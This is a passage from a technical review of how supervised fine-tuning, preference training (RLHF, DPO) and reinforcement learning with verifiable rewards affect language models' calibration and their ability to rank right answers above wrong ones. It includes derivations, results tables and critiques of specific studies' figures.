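The probe results partly support this reading. On NQ-Open, the probes got worse for every model and training method. Before LoRA fine-tuning, a probe detected Llama's errors better than sequence probability did (0.753 against 0.698), but afterwards it did worse (0.722 against 0.762). Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves uncertainty out of the activations, where a simple probe can read it, and into the model's outputs. An engineer who relies on a probe should therefore test it again after fine-tuning.

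### What happened to the confident errors

Hu and colleagues also sorted answers by whether they were right and whether the model was confident, counting an answer as confident if its uncertainty score was below that model's own median. For Llama on NQ-Open, with sequence probability as the signal, 65.1% of confident answers were right before fine-tuning and 72.7% after PiSSA. They also describe this figure as the share of right answers that were confident, but that does not fit the accuracy gains they report. The share of wrong answers that were confident fell from 34.7% by up to 5 points.

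The analysis uses each model's own median as the cutoff for confidence, so half of a model's answers count as confident however high its probabilities are. The analysis shows that the ranking improved, but it could not detect a general rise in confidence. A hospital that kept its old threshold, such as 0.8, might still receive more errors above that threshold than before.

Another analysis tracked the errors that the model had made confidently before fine-tuning. On TriviaQA with Llama, with confidence measured by semantic entropy, LoRA corrected 30% of these errors, made another 41% uncertain enough to detect, and left 29% as confident errors. These figures overstate the benefit of LoRA. Confidence scores built from random samples vary between runs, so some of the most confident errors would look less confident on a second run even without training. The analysis also leaves out answers that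 became confident errors after fine-tuning.

The study's main limits are that its models were small and that each was tested on the same kind of question it was trained on. Sun found that a model with a LoRA correction trained on different data scored 10 points below the original model on 100 TruthfulQA questions, so even the accuracy gains may not carry over to other kinds of question. Hu and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, which for TriviaQA and NQ-Open meant 2,500 questions, or about 39 updates. Longer training might produce the overconfidence that Wang and colleagues saw after accuracy had levelled off.

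A narrower study had similar results to Hu and colleagues'. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict people's next "like" in Luxembourgish data. Fine-tuning improved its accuracy, lowered its ECE to 0.0056 and widened the gap between its average confidence in right predictions (0.78) and wrong ones (0.66). This training was also in-domain, and predicting likes is quite different from recalling facts.

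### Training a model to prefer factual text

Supervised training needs a correct text to imitate. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) avoided this need in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* by comparing texts the model had written itself. They sampled several responses to each prompt, such as a request for a short biography, and split each response into separate claims. To score a claim, they either checked it against Wikipedia or turned it into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model and took the share that agreed with the most common answer. They then trained the model to prefer responses whose claims had a higher average score, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse texts.

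After ordinary supervised training, Llama 2 7B made 5.19 false claims and 12.19 true claims per biography. Training with the Wikipedia scores changed these to 2.00 false and 17.06 true, while training with the scores based on agreement changed them to 2.06 false and 11.31 true. Human checkers also found that the Wikipedia version raised the share of true claims in biographies by the older Llama 1 from 58% to 85%. *Mask-DPO* (2025), a later refinement, trains only on the true sentences of the better text and the false sentences of the worse one.

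This training may weaken the error signal, especially when the scores come from agreement. It steers a model away from claims it is unsure of, so the false claims that remain should tend to be ones the model makes consistently. Tian and colleagues' experiments do not settle this, because they count true and false claims but do not measure confidence after training. Hu and colleagues cite the work for "mixed calibration", but its experiments contain no such result.

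Band, Li and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring how training for accuracy affects a model's confidence in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained one version of Llama 2 7B with a reward for correct answers, similar in aim to Tian and colleagues' method, and another to include its confidence in the text. A person or another model read each text, used it to answer a related question and gave a probability for the answer. Band and colleagues used these probabilities to compute expected calibration error (ECE). The version trained to include its confidence had much lower ECE at similar or better accuracy. In a biography of a racing engineer, it gave 75% confidence for part of his career history, while the version trained only for accuracy stated everything without qualification.

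This comparison does not show that accuracy training made calibration worse. If a model states everything without hedging and readers fully believe it, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate, so correcting errors lowers ECE. The text gave readers no way to tell which statements to doubt, but such a model has that problem before training too.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence figure for each. When they rewarded accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the figures ended up above 0.9. They had more success teaching confidence first and then rewarding true claims. In the second stage, they applied updates only to the words of the claims, so that the reward did not act directly on the confidence figures. This stage raised accuracy on all three test sets. AUROC rose on two, for example from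 0.648 to 0.667 on FactBench, and fell from 0.688 to 0.676 on biographies. These changes are small, but they suggest that a model can become more factual without its confidence becoming much less informative.

### Training a model to admit uncertainty

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried to stop training data from teaching a model to state things it doesn't know. They split each model answer in the data into claims and estimated how familiar the model was with each one. For every token in a claim, they looked at the alternatives the model considered likely and computed

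certainty = (probability of alternatives that keep the meaning) / (probability of alternatives that keep or contradict it)

A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its tokens' certainties. Suppose a claim gives a city's population, and the model assigns 0.3 to the stated figure and 0.6 to conflicting ones. The certainty of that token is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. If the other tokens each have a certainty of 1, the claim's uncertainty is about 0.67.

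Wu and colleagues treated the most uncertain quarter of claims as unfamiliar. Their first method, UNITcut, deletes these claims before training and replaces an answer with an apology if nothing remains. The second, UNITref, keeps the full answer and adds a list of these claims at the end, so that the model learns to write such lists.

UNITcut produced more truthful text than ordinary fine-tuning in all 32 comparisons. With the full set of specialist questions, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49.6% to 54.4% for Qwen2.5 14B. Llama's answers also became less informative, winning fewer comparisons with a reference model. Gekhman and colleagues had found that new facts rarely cause hallucinations if training stops early, but Wu and colleagues saw the harm after only three passes through the data.

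These results measure truthfulness and informativeness but not confidence. UNITcut removes the kind of material that Wang and colleagues found good for calibration, so it could raise accuracy while making the model more overconfident. UNITref is more promising for someone who has to check the answers, because it shows which claims to check. But its training labels come from the model's own uncertainty rather than a check of the facts, so it can teach a model to report uncertainty it already has, but not to lower its high confidence in a false claim.

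Checking the facts does not necessarily make confidence more informative either. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1 mini to state a confidence based on how consistently it answered. Converting consistency into observed accuracy before training lowered ECE by 0.27 but did not improve discrimination, as is usual with recalibration.

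### Averaging over several versions of the model

Bayesian low-rank tuning tries to prevent overconfidence by learning a range of plausible corrections to the model instead of a single one. In the version that Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, propose, LoRA's correction becomes

B · D · A = z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + … + z_r b_r a_r

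Each term b_j a_j is one component of the correction, and z_j is a random switch that is either 0 or 1. Training sets the probability that each switch is 1. To answer a question, the system draws ten settings of the switches and averages the resulting probabilities. If five settings give option A a probability of 0.95 and the other five give it 0.05, its average is 0.50. An option's average stays high only when most of the settings give it a high probability.

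The table compares this method with plain LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. For the last two rows, the models were trained on OpenBookQA's science questions and then tested on college-level questions.

| | Accuracy, LoRA (%) | Accuracy, Bayesian (%) | ECE, LoRA (%) | ECE, Bayesian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 77.87 | 77.43 | 17.02 | 7.81 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.08 | 81.74 | 16.35 | 5.60 |
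| OpenBookQA | 87.90 | 88.24 | 9.77 | 3.12 |
| BoolQ | 89.58 | 89.43 | 8.69 | 1.82 |
| College chemistry | 45.83 | 50.00 | 32.46 | 14.58 |
| College physics | 42.36 | 47.22 | 38.41 | 15.46 |

The Bayesian method cut ECE by more than half in every row without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Plain LoRA was most overconfident on the unfamiliar college subjects, where it was right less than half the time, and even the Bayesian version was still poorly calibrated there. Drawing ten settings also made evaluation six to eight times slower than with plain LoRA.

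These multiple-choice results do not include AUROC. On TriviaQA, where the model wrote its own answers, the method reached an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.784 to 0.819 for three other Bayesian methods. Zhang and colleagues left plain LoRA out of that comparison, so it is unclear whether averaging helps identify wrong answers or mainly lowers confidence for all answers.

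## Training on human preferences

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on human preferences. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually uses the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Tian and colleagues used DPO to favour factual text.

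Raters respond to tone, length and helpfulness as well as accuracy. Preference training can therefore make a model more confident in an answer for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### Why the objective sharpens probabilities

Let π₀ be the model before preference training, π the model during training, and r(y) the reward for answer y to a given question. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

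J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

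Z does not depend on π, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The optimum therefore multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β = 0.5. Training multiplies the first answer's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08. In most reward models, a gap of 1 corresponds to 73% of raters preferring the first answer, so the trained model favours it more strongly than the raters do. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it also occurs on multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

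The effect on the error signal depends on which answers the raters prefer. The table applies the same formula to two two-option questions. The model initially assigns a probability of 0.80 to the right answer on the first question and 0.60 to the wrong answer on the second.

| Answer with the higher reward | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Right, 0.80 | Wrong, 0.60 |
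| The right answer to both questions | Right, 0.97 | Right, 0.83 |
| The model's first choice on both questions | Right, 0.97 | Wrong, 0.92 |
| Neither on the first question, the wrong answer on the second | Right, 0.80 | Wrong, 0.92 |

When raters prefer the truth, training corrects the model's error. When they prefer whatever the model already favoured, the model becomes overconfident but still ranks the right answer above the wrong one. If raters find a wrong answer appealing and are indifferent to the right one, the model learns to rank the wrong answer higher. Recalibration can correct the overconfidence but not the reversed ranking.

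DPO has the same optimum but can push probabilities further. It treats β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] as the reward and lowers the loss

−log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other)

where σ is the logistic function. If each pair has only one verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model that fits the pairs perfectly would drive the gap to infinity. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a related point: DPO depends on how far each response's probability has moved relative to the starting model, and nothing in its loss ties the absolute probability to the chance of being right.

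These formulas predict the direction of the effect but not its size, because real training stops before the optimum and mostly rewards whole responses to ordinary requests, not answers to test questions.

### Reward models and confident wording

Reward models could also favour confident wording directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. They added a line to each response stating a confidence from 0 to 10, with the number drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They compared the reward models' scores for two copies of the same response that differed only in this number.

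Leng and colleagues examined two models in detail, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DPO model. Both consistently scored a response higher when an added line gave it high confidence than when the line gave it low confidence, whether the response was the better or the worse one. The text was otherwise identical, so quality cannot explain the preference for high numbers. When they gave the worse response high confidence and the better one low confidence, the models preferred the worse response much more often than they had without the added lines.

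*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The main effect is a penalty for hedging, since emphatic statements also scored well below plain ones. People relied on plain and emphatic statements at similar rates (86% and 89%) but on hedged ones only 10% of the time.

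Such rewards encourage a model to drop hedges, including those that would have warned a user about a doubtful claim. Even at the highest temperature settings, the models in that study still used emphatic phrases more often than hedged ones.

### Calibration before and after preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence. On part of MMLU, OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answer options with how often those options were correct. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, but post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

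The gain in accuracy depended on the test. According to the learning site 1Cademy, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI reports a large improvement from RLHF on TruthfulQA, though it did not check whether the training data contained the test questions.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) reported that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless was badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Kadavath and colleagues described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

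The optimum above suggests that one temperature is enough when the reward gap between two answers is proportional to the gap between their starting log-probabilities. Training is then equivalent to lowering the temperature, and raising it again restores the original probabilities exactly. But if every first choice gets the same boost, as in the third row of the table, undoing the change takes a temperature of 2.4 for the first question and 5.9 for the second, so no single temperature works for both. Platt scaling can undo both changes because it can subtract a constant from the log-odds.

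Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why pre-training tends to produce calibrated answers. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when confidence matches accuracy, so training should remove any mismatch that the model can easily learn to correct. A reward for pleasing raters does not push the model to correct such mismatches, so their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training, though it does not rule it out.

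One study measured calibration in more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each question, it sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In one Mistral 7B lineage, the base model and its supervised fine-tuned version were both better calibrated than the version further trained on preferences with DPO. This is good evidence that preference training can worsen calibration.

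Preference training does not always damage calibration. Xiao and colleagues found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated, and chose other models for their experiments because those were worse calibrated. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a slightly lower ECE after DPO (0.101) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.112). However, its confidence scores came from verifiers and judges, so they are weak evidence about the model's own token probabilities.

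### Whether the ranking gets worse

Evidence that preference training harms discrimination is much weaker. Hashimoto and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with supervised fine-tuning only, with RLHF, and with DPO. They used the same four tasks and prediction–rejection ratio as in their decoding experiments. RLHF lowered the ratio on trivia questions but tended to raise it on translation, and they found no general decline. DPO raised it in fewer cases than RLHF did.

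Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that a "squeezing effect" explains DPO's weaker results. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and much of that probability can move to the token that was already most likely. PPO is thought to avoid this effect. But a different group trained the DPO model, using an iterative version of DPO, so differences in data or training could also explain the weaker results.

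The trivia result also depends on word overlap, which long answers distort, as they did in the DoLa experiments. Overlap with the reference answers fell from 53.00 after supervised fine-tuning to 5.75 after RLHF, probably because the answers became longer. RLHF may therefore have changed what the ratio measured as well as the quality of the confidence signal.

Leng and colleagues marked answers as right or wrong, which avoids this problem. They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO and asked it to state its confidence after each answer. The table shows results before and after PPO when the model answered without reasoning.

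| | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.2 → 11.0 | 0.861 → 0.884 | 0.518 → 0.502 |
| SciQ (science) | 87.3 → 91.1 | 0.093 → 0.068 | 0.607 → 0.651 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8 → 76.4 | 0.208 → 0.173 | 0.589 → 0.582 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1 → 46.5 | 0.461 → 0.425 | 0.551 → 0.544 |
| Object counting | 48.3 → 49.1 | 0.505 → 0.508 | 0.521 → 0.499 |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0 → 50.5 | 0.431 → 0.408 | 0.518 → 0.494 |

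ECE fell on four of the six tests after PPO, although Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO worsened calibration. ECE probably fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. For a model that is overconfident throughout, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives average confidence. By this calculation, average stated confidence rose on all six tests, for example from 87% to 89% on TruthfulQA.

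AUROC fell on five of the six tests, by at most 0.023. When the model reasoned first, AUROC rose on five of the six. Most of the values are close to 0.5 both before and after training, so the model's stated confidence did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even before training.

Huang and colleagues followed Llama and Mistral models through successive training stages and found that DPO and reinforcement learning on checked answers multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. This suggests more harm but does not establish it, because a general rise in confidence could produce the same increase without changing how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. In that case, a higher confidence threshold would remove the extra errors.

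*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards, although its accuracy improved. The selection effect could account for some of this fall if DPO mainly corrected errors that the model would have flagged. The preferred responses in this experiment were the correct ones, so the result does not show what happens when training rewards what people like.

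### Repairing calibration

Xiao and colleagues tried to restore calibration in four preference-trained models. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, then tested it on 2,000 others from the same three datasets. They compared this fine-tuning with temperature scaling.

| | ECE after preference training (%) | ECE with temperature scaling (%) | ECE with fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning (%) |
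|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 62.3 → 64.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 43.4 → 44.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 62.1 → 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 63.3 → 65.1 |

Fine-tuning beat temperature scaling on all four models. On ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, fine-tuning was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, about equal for Llama and slightly worse for Vicuna. An engineer who needs calibration on unfamiliar questions may therefore gain little from the extra training.

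A second version, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised Llama's accuracy to 83.4% but left its ECE at 9.0%. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model cannot be perfectly calibrated above a certain accuracy. This limit may apply to their training, but it does not apply to confidence scores in general, since the first model in the stock example had an ECE of 0 at 95% accuracy.

Other repairs need less labelled data or adjust confidence more finely. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates confidence against a pre-trained model instead of marked answers. The method lowered ECE from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With the small Gemma 3 12B as the reference, it lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

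In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token. They report calibration 10 to 50% better than earlier methods on three tests after RLHF. Because the temperature varies between answers, this method can improve or worsen their ranking by confidence.

Leng and colleagues trained the reward model to score a preferred response higher when it came with high stated confidence, and a rejected response higher when it came with low stated confidence. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO with this reward model lowered Llama's ECE on all six tests in the table above. AUROC rose on three and fell on three, so the change improved calibration without consistently improving the ranking of answers by confidence.

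Adding the same confidence comparisons to DPO worked better. On Mistral 7B, AUROC rose on all six tests, both with and without reasoning. On school mathematics with reasoning, it rose from 0.525 to 0.718, while accuracy rose from 57.2% to 61.6%. Further DPO on the same responses without the confidence comparisons gave an AUROC of only 0.595, so most of the improvement came from teaching the model when to state high confidence. The training labels recorded which response was preferred, not which was correct, but they probably helped because the rejected responses in this data were more often wrong.

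## Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct, for example by comparing a final number with a known solution or running a program against tests. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. A confident tone does not increase the reward, so one might expect RLVR to damage the error signal less than preference training, which rewards what raters like.

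Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. Whether confidence also becomes worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. Neither of the two theoretical arguments offered to explain the overconfidence works as stated.

### How GRPO works

The reward R(y) for a response y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training tries to maximise the average reward

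J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · R(y)

which is simply the probability that the model π answers correctly. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, so the model loses nothing by guessing.

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G responses, often eight, and the checker gives each one a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

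A_i = (r_i − m) / σ

where m is the mean reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, m is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO raises the probability of every token in the right responses and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. To keep updates small, it ignores any further gain once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, typically about 20%, from its value when the model wrote the response.

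If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore correct an error that the model makes in some of its attempts, but not one that it makes every time, unless training on other questions fixes it. Through the same selection effect described earlier, the remaining errors will tend to be the consistent ones, which are also the hardest to detect.

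*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward also does not depend on the model's confidence. A right answer earns 1 whether that confidence is 0.3 or 0.99.

### Measurements before and after training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, in the mode that skips the model's usual long reasoning. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, leaving much less room for confidence to differ between right and wrong answers.

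Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. They probably also adjusted for length, because a 1,000-token solution could otherwise reach 0.88 only if its tokens had an average probability of about 0.9999. If so, the figure reflects how predictable the model's wording is as well as its confidence in the answer.

To measure overconfidence, they added a variant of ECE called positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

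PCE = Σ_{m: conf(B_m) > acc(B_m)} (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Their reason is that ECE can fall during training just because accuracy rises. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.98 has an ECE of 0.58 at 40% accuracy and 0.38 at 60%, although its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. This criticism of ECE is fair, but PCE has the same problem. Every answer in this example is in an overconfident bin, so PCE equals ECE and falls by the same amount.

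Ma and colleagues report that PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their results table lists these figures as averages over five mathematics tests, although in the text they attribute them to AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. On AIME 2024 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505 while ECE fell from 0.461 to 0.370.

These numbers do not fit the definitions of PCE and ECE. PCE leaves out some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, but after training it is larger on all five tests. ECE also can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. With an average confidence of 0.98 and the reported accuracy of 42.5%, ECE on AIME 2024 would have to be at least 0.55. The confidence curve may come from different data, such as the training problems. These inconsistencies make the exact size of the overconfidence unreliable, though the rise in confidence is believable.

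AUROC is more useful here. The table shows results before and after GRPO. The accuracy figures come from the runs that measured token probability.

| | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7 → 90.4 | 0.743 → 0.726 | 0.566 → 0.475 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5 → 42.5 | 0.750 → 0.736 | 0.674 → 0.556 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 → 29.2 | 0.796 → 0.742 | 0.612 → 0.568 |
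| AMC 2023 | 63.2 → 76.1 | 0.832 → 0.850 | 0.567 → 0.519 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4 → 63.9 | 0.759 → 0.693 | 0.627 → 0.544 |

The average score for token probability fell from 0.776 to 0.749. (The paper prints 0.796 for the first figure, but its five scores average 0.776.) This drop of 0.027 is small compared with the 11-point gain in accuracy, and the selection effect could explain all of it. Stated confidence was already not very informative before training. It got worse on all five tests, by 0.077 on average, and ended up close to useless.

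After GRPO training on programming problems, by contrast, both accuracy and AUROC rose on all three tests. AUROC went from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821. The selection effect cannot explain these improvements. So RLVR does not always make confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, even in the study that argues most strongly that it harms calibration.

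Fan and colleagues help explain why stated confidence does so badly. They calculated how many different confidence values a model effectively uses with the formula 1 / Σ p_v², where p_v is the share of answers given confidence v. If a model states a confidence of 1.0 for 90% of its answers and 0.9 for the other 10%, the count is about 1.2. After GRPO, the count was below ten, and right and wrong answers shared the same few values. The same was true before training, so RLVR is not the main cause.

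### Does maximising accuracy require overconfidence?

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is a structural consequence of RLVR. In their first proposition, they claim that without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single right response. Their proof relies on J being linear in the probabilities, since a linear function over a set of distributions reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has probability 1.

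Accuracy reaches its maximum when a model puts all its probability on one right response, but any other distribution over right responses is also optimal, as the paper acknowledges in its appendix. If a question has three right responses, a model that gives them probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 has an accuracy of 100%, and so does one that gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The proof shows that putting all the probability on one response is optimal, but it doesn't show that training must lead to that result.

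Training may still move some way toward it. Consider a simple model with a separate score for every response and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of J with respect to the score of response y is

π(y) · (R(y) − J)

If two right responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong ones share the other 0.5, the slopes of expected reward with respect to the right responses' logits are 0.20 and 0.05. The more common response gains faster, so the gap widens. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty like the one in preference training, which would have prevented this. The optimum under that penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

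*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with RLVR on medical cases that have several plausible diagnoses, then ran it three times per case. Its diversity score was 0.62, where 1 means all three diagnoses differ. They don't give this score for the model before training, so the result shows that the trained model repeats diagnoses, but not how much of the repetition RLVR caused.

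A model that puts all its probability on one response is not overconfident if that response is right. The harm comes on new questions, where the model may be just as certain but wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that a model's scores change smoothly with the input, so a model that is nearly certain on a training question will also be nearly certain on slight variations of it, some of which have different answers. This holds for slight variations, but an unfamiliar competition problem differs more from the training questions. Extending the argument to such problems requires the further claim that certainty carries over to new questions more readily than correctness does. This claim is plausible and would fit their measurements, but only experiments can establish it.

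### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

According to the second proposition, when a model is overconfident, the change that most improves its accuracy conflicts with the change that most improves its calibration. Let a be the model's accuracy on a question, φ(y) its confidence in response y, and c the average of φ over its responses. Calibration improves when a loss such as |c − a| decreases.

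To compare the two directions, Ma and colleagues use an inner product that is positive when the gradients agree and negative when they conflict. If training can adjust the probability of each response freely, the inner product of the gradients of two averages equals the covariance of the quantities being averaged. Lowering c then gives

inner product = −Cov(R, φ)

which is negative whenever the model is more confident in its right responses. The intuition is sound as far as it goes. One way to lower average confidence is to write fewer confident responses, and those are the ones more often right.

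But this calculation holds the target a fixed, and a is the model's own accuracy, which training changes. Raising accuracy is another way to close the gap between c and a. Including that effect adds a term:

inner product = Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)

The sign of this expression is easy to find. Let φ_right and φ_wrong be the model's average confidence in its right and wrong responses. Then Var(R) = a(1 − a) and Cov(R, φ) = a(1 − a)(φ_right − φ_wrong), so

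inner product = a(1 − a) · [1 − (φ_right − φ_wrong)]

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the bracket cannot be negative. It is zero only if every right response has a confidence of 1 and every wrong one has 0, and such a model isn't overconfident. The inner product is therefore positive for any overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If accuracy is 40%, and average confidence is 0.95 for right responses and 0.85 for wrong ones, the fixed-target version gives −0.024 and the moving-target version gives +0.216. The sign is the same for the squared gap (c − a)².

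Both calculations are correct under their own assumptions. The conflict arises when an engineer treats measured accuracy as a fixed label and trains confidence toward it by changing which responses the model writes. RLVR has no calibration term, so the conflict does not apply to it. Ma and colleagues propose a remedy, DCPO, that rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, which makes sense whether or not the conflict is universal.

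### Dividing by the standard deviation

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a different cause of overconfidence in GRPO's formula. Their models predicted the probability p̂ of a partly random event, and the reward was log p̂ if the event occurred and log(1 − p̂) if it did not. On average, this reward is highest when p̂ equals the true probability.

Two experiments compared ordinary GRPO with a version that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, σ. In one, Qwen3 4B predicted whether turning down a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. In the other, a minimal simulated model learned the success rates of 20 categories.

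| | ECE, GRPO | ECE, without division | AUROC, GRPO | AUROC, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcomes | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same in both versions. AUROC here measures how well predictions separate events that happened from those that did not. In the simulation, GRPO pushed every prediction to the lowest or highest value available. PPO and one other algorithm that does not divide by σ were also well calibrated.

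A group of two predictions shows why. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and the model predicts 0.7 once and 0.8 once. If the event happens, the reward for 0.8 is above the group mean by 0.067. If it does not, the reward is below the mean by 0.203. Weighted by the true probabilities, the average advantage of predicting 0.8 is

0.7 × 0.067 − 0.3 × 0.203 = −0.014

so training correctly discourages it. Dividing by σ turns both differences into exactly 1:

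0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

Training now encourages the overconfident prediction, because the division removes the information that overconfidence loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. Larger groups reduce this distortion, but it still favors overconfidence.

The gene result may overstate the effect a careful engineer would see. Bereket and Leskovec wanted to know where the GRPO model would end up, so they evaluated it late in training, after its reward on validation data had begun to fall. For the other algorithms, they used the checkpoint with the best validation reward.

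More importantly, this mechanism does not explain what Ma and colleagues measured. In ordinary RLVR, a right answer to a mathematics problem is right every time, so each group has only one σ, and dividing by it scales all the advantages for that question equally. This gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions but does not change which responses GRPO favours. Removing the division makes sense when training a model to predict uncertain events, but there is little reason to expect it to fix overconfidence in a model trained only on whether its answers are right.

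### Why studies of reasoning models disagree

Two studies of finished reasoning models appear to contradict each other. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* tested four commercial models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 model. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found six open reasoning models better calibrated than counterparts that answer more directly in 33 of 36 settings.

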